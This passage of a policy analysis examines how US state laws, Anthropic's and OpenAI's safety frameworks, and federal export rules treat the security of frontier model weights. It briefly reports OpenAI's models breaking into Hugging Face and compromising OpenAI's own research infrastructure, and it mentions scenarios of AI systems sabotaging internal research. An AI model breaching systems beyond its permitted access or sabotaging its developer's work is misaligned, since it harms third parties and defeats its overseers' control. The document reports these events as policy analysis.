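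California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required cybersecurity safeguards before training began and outside audits afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting to its focus on the largest models and calling for rules that could adapt. SB 53 was also weakened before it passed. According to the committee's analysis, the July 2025 draft required a framework that set out weight security "in specific detail", with yearly outside audits of compliance from 2030. By September the legislature had dropped both requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed it to lobbying by the technology industry.

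As enacted, SB 53 mentions due care only in its opening findings, which state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks (AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The operative sections impose no duty of due care and do not penalize carelessness as such. But the act preserves every duty that a firm has under other laws, so a developer that complies with SB 53 could still face a negligence claim.

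### Standards and best practice

Several other provisions could still give the duty some content. The most promising is the first item on the list, which requires the developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a recognised standard for weight security existed, every large developer would have to address it publicly.

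Firms have little to incorporate so far, since NIST's data centre analysis is only a draft and RAND's scale is not a compliance standard. "Industry-consensus" best practice may be a weak requirement, because RAND's experts largely agreed only on SL1 and SL2, which don't cover insiders. The clause also requires only a description, so a firm could write that it considered a standard and adopted the parts that suited its systems. But once a firm claims to meet a standard, that claim becomes part of a framework it must comply with. A good standard for weights could therefore make SB 53 considerably stronger without amendment, if firms chose to commit to it.

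### False statements and redactions

Section 22757.12 prohibits large developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. It also prohibits any frontier developer, large or small, from misleading the public about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. One example is a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

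This prohibition also covers statements outside the framework. If a firm's framework says little about security but its chief executive publicly claims that no criminal group could steal the weights, the attorney general could test that claim against the facts. However, the prohibition exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. It also applies only to what a firm chooses to say, so a firm can reduce its exposure by saying less.

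Redaction makes the statements harder to check. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Weight security falls under at least two of those grounds, so it is likely to be among the most heavily redacted parts of a framework. For instance, a firm might publish its promise to limit how fast data can leave its servers but redact the limit. The limit would presumably still bind the firm, since it remains part of the framework, but outsiders could not tell whether the firm had kept to it.

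The firm must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require the firm to send that text to the state. The attorney general would have to seek it in an investigation, probably with a subpoena like the one served on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

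Employees are another possible source. The act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has violated the law. A security engineer who knew that the firm had ignored its own data limit could report it. The September amendments removed this protection for contractors, which matters because firms often hire outsiders to test their defences.

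### Whether a firm may weaken its framework

A developer may lawfully lower its own standard. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification. The law does not set a test for an adequate justification or require an official to approve the change. For example, a firm could replace a promise to stop state-backed hackers with a promise to stop ordinary criminals, and give as its justification that the stronger protection slowed its research.

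The prohibition on misleading statements constrains firms somewhat. If a firm cited a new threat assessment when its real motive was cost, the attorney general might call the explanation misleading. Publicity may also deter some firms, since journalists and customers can compare the two versions unless the firm has redacted the relevant passage.

The 30-day period also creates uncertainty, because the public may see a change only after the firm has made it, and Section 22757.12 doesn't specify which version binds the firm in the meantime. If a theft occurred during those weeks, the firm might argue that it had already adopted the weaker version. A change made after the theft would not excuse an earlier breach.

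### Incident reports and penalties

California requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The July 2025 draft treated any unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident. Under the enacted version, a spy could copy a leading model and the developer would not have to tell the state unless somebody was later hurt or the theft led to another reportable incident. The harm might come years later and be hard to trace to the stolen copy. The EU Code requires signatories to report the theft itself within five days.

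When an incident does qualify, the developer has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The developer must briefly describe the incident and explain why it qualifies, but doesn't have to identify the safeguards that failed, which an investigator would need to know to judge the firm's care.

Penalties are modest for companies of this size. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and lets only the attorney general sue for it. For the smallest company that the framework duty covers, $1 million is just under 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million. The total in California could be higher if a firm broke several promises,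 but the section doesn't define what counts as one violation. Industry groups, however, complained that a firm might pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

### Two firms and one gang

Suppose two large developers publish frameworks. Firm A promises to protect its weights against organised criminals and insiders, keep them off staff laptops, and hire an outside team each year to try to steal them. It keeps every promise except the annual test, which it postpones because its engineers are busy with a product launch. Firm B promises only to encrypt its stored weights and limit access to authorised staff. It does both, but it authorises nearly everyone who asks.

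A criminal gang then steals weights from both firms. Firm A's weights were better protected, but it is in breach because it failed "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". It was already in violation when it skipped the test, before the theft. Firm B has probably complied, because its framework covered the required subject and it kept every promise it made.

Firm A could have avoided liability by removing the yearly test from its framework and publishing the revision before the test was due. Next time, its lawyers will probably suggest doing this or writing that the firm "aims to" commission outside tests. The law therefore gives careful firms a reason to promise less, but it also makes their remaining promises more credible.

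The attorney general could argue either that Firm B failed to publish a "compliant document", because two short promises do not really describe how a firm approaches security, or that B misled the public elsewhere, perhaps in its advertising. Neither argument depends on whether B took enough care. A foreign government harmed by both thefts could use SB 53 to show that A broke its promises, but the act would provide no benchmark for judging B.

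### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without extra safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. The complaint did not concern weight security, but it shows how hard it can be to enforce a framework that the developer wrote itself.

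The two sides disagreed about what the framework required. The extra measures depended on how autonomously the model could work. According to Fortune, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked enough autonomy to require them, because an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

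SB 53 doesn't specify whether ambiguity in a framework should be resolved for or against the firm that wrote it. The act's provisions are to be liberally construed to serve their purpose, which might help the attorney general, but that rule applies to the statute, not the frameworks. Commitments about weights could easily be ambiguous. If a firm promised "strict" access controls for the weights of "highly capable" models, a court would have to decide what both phrases meant.

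Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law lets a firm adopt whatever voluntary plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. Its later action against OpenAI followed a different event, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), it opened a formal investigation in August, served its subpoena in September and sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

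The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a Politico report that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, California's frontier AI act. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in under the act, even though it prompted a state lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and has since asked California for a tougher law.

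### New York: more detail and a dedicated office

New York's legislature passed a different version of the RAISE Act in 2025. The New York State Senate's original bill would have required a developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the resulting compromise, which used much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

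The weight clause in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats California's word for word, including the phrase "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". But the sentence introducing New York's list requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A regulator could more easily reject Firm B's two short promises under New York's wording. However, a firm can describe weak security in detail, so the change affects what firms write more than how well they protect the weights.

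The amended act's main addition is an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. It adds no outside audit and no substantive duty to safeguard weights. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. The office could probably require firms to explain which attackers they plan for, which would make their choices easier to compare. A rule that set a minimum level of attacker capability for firms to protect against would be harder to defend, because the act gives the office power to implement its provisions and none of them sets a level of security.

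### Illinois: an audit of the firm's own promises

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The act requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" securing model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", wording identical to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish and comply with a framework begins a year later.

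| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Description of weight security | How the firm "approaches" it | "In detail", how the firm "handles" it | How the firm "approaches" it |
| Minimum attacker or list of controls | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Theft of weights reportable | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury |
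| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois act's main innovation is its third-party audit. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The audit covers the developer's compliance, although DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. Every year, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

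This would have helped with Firm A, because an auditor would probably have noticed the missing test, perhaps before the gang arrived. The auditor can also read the unredacted framework, so someone outside the company could see a secret data limit. Firm B, however, would receive a favourable report each year, because the auditor measures it against its own two promises. The act therefore adds an outside check, but the developer still chooses the security target and the controls.

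The audit has other limits. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the *safety* of frontier models, but the act doesn't specifically require experience in defending or breaking into networks. It also doesn't require a test attack. The public sees a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and if the state requests the full report, that copy can be redacted too. A cautious reader in another country could therefore learn that a firm had kept its promises, but perhaps wouldn't learn what they were.

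### The case for "trust but verify"

The main defence of these laws comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group wrote for Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047. The report, published in June 2025, argued that frontier developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, so policymakers need to get that information from them before they can regulate well. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette makers had concealed what they knew about lung cancer.

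*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that regulating early may lock in bad policy, while regulating late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Later legislation can then draw on what the state has learned. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

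When Anthropic supported SB 53, it warned that without a legal requirement, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law prevents a firm from quietly abandoning its framework, but competition can still lower the standard because a firm may weaken its framework if it does so publicly.

The argument from expertise is weaker for weight security than for most of what these laws cover. A developer may well know best how its model behaves, but intelligence agencies and security companies have much of the knowledge about stopping spies and criminals. A state could set a minimum level of attacker that developers must defend against, as the EU Code does, and it wouldn't need to know anything about a model's inner workings to do so.

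The argument from evidence also has a problem here. Legislators need to know about thefts and failed controls to learn which defences work, but most thefts are not reportable and firms may redact the details of their defences. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated figures on critical incidents each year. Those figures could show no thefts of weights even if several had occurred.

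Singer and colleagues accept some of these limits. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In their view, the state also still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Three contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in that decision. One member of the writing group, who also co-led the 2025 California report, now works at Anthropic, an adviser is now at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Singer and colleagues' report discloses all three moves and says that the contributors worked on it before they moved.

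The state laws have one advantage over the EU Code for judging diligence from abroad. Signatories to the Code may publish little about their security, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish the framework itself, though parts of it may be redacted. A foreign government can therefore compare what each firm has promised.

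## The developers' own frameworks and the clauses that tie them to rivals

The state laws let each developer decide what its framework says, so they require only as much security for weights as the developer chooses to promise. AI companies began publishing such frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, make some of their promises depend on what their competitors do.

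### Separate documents for the law and for company policy

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two frameworks. To satisfy SB 53, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "will remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California law and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

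The split matters because SB 53 penalises a firm for departing from the framework it publishes under the act. If Anthropic weakened a security promise in the RSP but kept every promise in its compliance framework, California's attorney general probably could not allege a breach of that framework. The act's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk should still cover false claims about security in the RSP, but it would not stop a firm from openly lowering its standard.

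OpenAI's legally required document covers weight security briefly. OpenAI lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. It limits how fast staff can draw data through interfaces to the weights, screens employees and contractors, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. The headings closely follow those in Appendix 4 of the EU Code, so the Code seems to have shaped a document that binds the firm in California.

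OpenAI's text, however, leaves out the Code's numbers. OpenAI promises "regular review" of access permissions, while the Code requires a review at least every six months. It also gives no key length for encryption, which the Code sets at 256 bits or more. OpenAI names insider threats but doesn't say how skilled or well funded an insider it means to stop. An auditor from Illinois who checked the firm against this text would find several controls to verify but no security target.

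### What the frameworks have in common

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements and quoted the relevant passages. Eleven cover weight security; the one from Naver, a South Korean company, does not. Nine define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. METR also placed clauses from the EU Code and SB 53 beside the companies' own words, much as Stelling and colleagues had done with an earlier draft of the Code.

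Under most of the frameworks, the firm tests a model for dangerous abilities and applies stronger safeguards if a result is above a threshold. METR's excerpts from five large developers show that the firms differ in how they define the thresholds and in which dangers they cover.

| Developer | What triggers stronger protection | Dangers covered | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Deployment and development |
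| Meta | Moderate, high and critical levels, based on how much the model helps to carry out a catastrophic scenario | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Deployment and development |
| Microsoft | Low, medium, high and critical levels, judged qualitatively | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Deployment and development |
| Amazon | "Critical Capability Thresholds" in each area of risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Deployment |
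| xAI | Numerical thresholds and test scores | Malicious use; loss of control | Deployment |

The last column matters for theft because a spy can take a model before its launch. METR found conditions for halting deployment at all five developers, but it doesn't list Amazon or xAI among the firms with conditions for halting *development*. A firm that promises only to delay a launch could finish training a model it can't yet protect and keep the weights on its servers.

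METR's counts do not measure the quality of anyone's security. One sentence about access controls counts as much as several pages, and METR gave no scores. The comparison also became outdated quickly, because it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and a version of OpenAI's framework that the company was rewriting by August.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on attackers and controls

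The two companies' voluntary policies go further than their legal duties. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. The table below combines these policies with OpenAI's legal framework and Anthropic's log of changes to its policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
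| Attackers named | Opportunistic thieves at the lowest threshold; well-resourced groups and leading states in its recommendations for the whole industry | "External and internal adversaries", with no level of skill or budget |
| Attackers excluded | Sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised | None named |
| Main controls | Temporary access to weights with approval from several people; research tools without direct access to weights | Encryption, multi-party approval, logs, rate limits, staff screening |
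| Outside checks | Review of some risk reports; a roughly yearly review of whether the firm followed its own procedures | Regular security audits, certification and test attacks |
| Trigger for stronger protection | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to sabotage, or to automate research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or self-improvement |
| Role of competitors | Some promises to delay a model apply only if competitors are behind or are also careful | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones |

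OpenAI has the stronger provisions on outside security checks. It requires regular third-party audits for models at its High level, and its legal framework cites ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on whether a firm's controls worked over a period. Both give the firm considerable freedom to choose which controls and systems the auditor examines, so a firm could pass both without planning for an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

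Anthropic's outside reviews mainly cover subjects other than security. It must commission a full external review of a risk report if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. It must also arrange a review, which may be private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for one. The reviewers need expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, which is different from expertise in preventing break-ins and hacking. The yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without assessing its security.

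Anthropic's security target is clearer than OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic states which attackers it does not plan to stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post in the newsletter ailabwatch, criticised OpenAI for omitting such a statement and cited Anthropic's policy as the model. It also called for transparent outside audits, or at least claims specific enough to test, such as that a competent team had tried a particular attack and failed. If an insider stole weights from each company, a court could tell from Anthropic's documents whether the company had promised to stop that kind of insider, whereas the parties would have to argue over whether OpenAI had.

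### The ASL-3 security standard from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's policy is also the easiest to follow over time, because the company publishes old versions with reasons for each change. The policy originally relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 is the set for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. One part of it covers misuse by customers, and the other, on security, covers the theft of weights.

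In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. It also published a list of planned controls, several of them demanding, which it described as non-binding. According to Anthropic's log (2026), staff would lose permanent access to the weights and need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval for temporary access. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices.

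The same log shows how a firm can revise a rule that it has broken. Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would help avoid rushed tests. The firm that missed the deadline also set the new one, though its reason may well be good and a regulator might have made the same decision.

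The change most relevant to theft came on 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 expanded the threats the ASL-3 security standard did not cover to include all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

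Anthropic gave two reasons in the policy's changelog. First, the weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards for anyone who uses it) than from theft. It added that too few employees could steal the weights to change the level of risk much. Second, its other scenario involved AI systems sabotaging research inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

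Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but the first part has a weakness. Stolen weights are easy to copy, so one insider can put an unguarded model in the hands of many people. The number of potential thieves therefore matters less than what a thief would do with the weights. The argument works better for a spy, whose employer would probably keep the weights secret, than for a disgruntled engineer who posts them online.

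The exclusion is also inconsistent with other standards. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, and two months after Anthropic's change, the EU Code made protection against them part of the minimum for every signatory. Anthropic signed the Code, so it must defend against a group that its own voluntary standard partly excludes. It acknowledged the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced this promise with a list of the company's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other firms do, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to following alone.

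ASL-3 is now on Anthropic's list of company plans. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve it for models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and to apply protections at least as strong to models that can help design new ones. For those more dangerous models, Anthropic's industry list recommends a stricter standard than the company itself promises, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which is the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state-backed groups.

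The same gap exists for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models defend against users backed by leading states and against malicious staff with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Its own plan is largely research and monitoring. It will keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour. It will also fund "moonshot" projects on unprecedented levels of security, which it had launched by April 2026.

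Anthropic also stopped defining future levels by lists of controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It now says a developer should instead make a strong argument that particular attackers will not succeed. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback, that two developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment requires. It concludes that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic, which has revised its own standard more openly than any other company, therefore doesn't regard self-set standards as a good permanent arrangement.

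### How the clauses on competitors work

OpenAI's clause is a permission to do less. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards that it requires in the same area of risk, on three conditions:

- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
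- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and provide evidence that they are.

It is not entirely clear that the clause covers weight security. Much of the framework treats "safeguards" and "security controls" as separate, which suggests that OpenAI could relax only its protections against misuse, but the next section uses "safeguards" for both. Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. The group only advises. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

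Anthropic's version, in an appendix dating from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), consists of promises to do more. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make the same argument, and it must then "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

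These promises leave out an important case. Suppose four companies have models that can automate AI research. Three of them, including Anthropic, could defend their weights against leading state-backed groups if they accepted a delay, but the fourth has weak security. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and not all its competitors are careful. If the fourth company's security were as good as the other two competitors', one of the promises would apply. As things stand, Anthropic's own plans would still apply, and it says it may pause in other circumstances, but pausing would be its choice.

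The two clauses also assign the burden of proof differently, which matters a great deal when companies keep their security secret. OpenAI must keep its full safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor is careless. Anthropic follows its own plans unless it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful or it is in the lead, in which case the higher standard binds it. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in.

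Such information is scarce, because firms can redact the security parts of their frameworks and may contest any outside assessment, as Anthropic did with RAND's. This secrecy protects the standard under OpenAI's wording but tends to keep it low under Anthropic's.

Anthropic has a procedural check that OpenAI's clause lacks. If a major reason for going ahead is the argument that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors, as far as the company knows them, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

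### Whether one careless firm makes the others' security pointless

Anthropic defends its approach as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would fall behind and lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

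The argument seems especially strong for theft. A foreign government that wants a powerful model needs only one copy, and will presumably look for it where security is worst. Extra security at one company achieves little if an equivalent model is easy to steal from another. The EU Code reflects a version of this reasoning, since it lifts the duty to protect a model once anyone can download a better one.

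Some simple arithmetic shows how far the argument goes. Suppose three firms hold equally capable models. Each year thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the weights from each of two careful firms, and a 30% chance of stealing them from a careless one. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy escapes is

1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.70) ≈ 33%.

The figure would fall only to 31% if one of the careful firms made its weights impossible to steal, but to 6% if the careless firm matched the other two. On these invented numbers, Anthropic is right that most of the possible improvement would come from the weakest firm.

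But a careful firm in this example still has good reason to maintain its security. If it let its own risk rise from 2% to 30%, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 33% to 52%. A firm's own risk matters in proportion to the chance that no equivalent copy leaks from anyone else, which here is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%. Its security becomes pointless only when a leak elsewhere is almost certain or has already happened. OpenAI's first condition would probably forbid it to relax its security in a case like this, because the overall risk would clearly increase.

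The calculation assumes that thefts are independent and that the firms' models are equivalent, and both assumptions are doubtful. A thief who succeeds at the careless firm may not bother with the others, which would make a careful firm's security matter less. But models are rarely equivalent. If the careful firm has the best model, a thief can't get the same thing elsewhere, so that firm's security matters more. The calculation also treats a second theft as harmless, though a terrorist group might steal a model that a foreign government already has.

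The main objection to these clauses is that they can let the standard fall over time. Suppose OpenAI can withstand state-backed hackers and a competitor can stop only amateurs. If the other conditions were met, OpenAI could drop to a level that stops professional criminals and still be "more protective". A third firm with the same clause could do the same. Each could honestly claim to be better than the worst firm, but the clause does not limit how bad that firm can be. The careless firm would have no new reason to improve, and its poor security would be less embarrassing once its rivals had lowered theirs.

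A foreign government trying to judge a developer's care therefore can't determine the standard from the developer's own document alone. It would also have to know how well the competitors protected their weights at the time, and what the developer knew about them. A decision at another company, perhaps in another country, could change the standard overnight.

Anthropic's recommendations also say that the security a developer needs should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers and states within such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If two rival governments joined one, the recommended level of protection in both countries might fall, and it would rise again if one of them left, even if the models had not changed.

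### What the firms did in 2026

As written, OpenAI's commitment for its most dangerous models is unusually strict. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 framework did not specify these safeguards or controls, and OpenAI expected to update it before a model reached that level.

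OpenAI's framework was tested in August 2026, a month after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models. The largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and required stronger sandboxes for code that models write. Some Astra tasks had resumed, but many remained paused until they met the new requirements.

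OpenAI was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new measures met a Critical standard, which the framework left OpenAI to specify. OpenAI clearly did more than the minimum. It accepted delays to its research, and the new model monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But the April 2025 text contained no list of measures that an outsider could check these against. The episode suggests that outsiders may be unable to verify whether a firm has kept a strict promise, even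 when the firm takes it seriously.

In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

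The outcome is consistent with Anthropic's promises, which concern weights rather than customer records. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic is keeping them, because an attack that reached only business systems doesn't test the defences around the weights. The attack's route is more worrying than its outcome, because Anthropic itself recommends central control of third-party applications as a precaution against opportunistic theft, the lowest level of threat in its policy.

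Outside testing of this kind may be becoming normal practice. The researchers from Hacktron broke into OpenAI in September, and in November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help attack its defences. Later that month it named four outside organisations, including METR, that would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. None of these is specifically about protecting weights from theft, so the most independent scrutiny OpenAI has accepted may not cover the risk that SB 53's clause on weights addresses.

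Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The delay is some evidence against the bleakest reading of the clauses on competitors, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for proof that its rivals would do the same. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide what counts as enough improvement to end it.

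In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledged that the company's models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure during the Hugging Face incident. It argued that the whole industry needed stronger security standards and that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control, which would take part of the decision away from the firms.

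## United States federal attempts to prescribe controls

The US federal government has once come close to prescribing how developers must protect model weights. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published a rule with a detailed list of security measures for the most advanced models. It announced the rule's withdrawal four months later, before any firm had to comply. Since then, Congress has ordered the Defense Department to write security requirements for its own AI suppliers, and the White House has set up a review of powerful models under criteria it keeps secret.

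### A licence to move weights abroad

The measures appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive technology. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. The controls would have covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country.

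The Bureau planned to deny licences by default for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and 18 other listed places, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, because weights are easy to copy and hard to get back.

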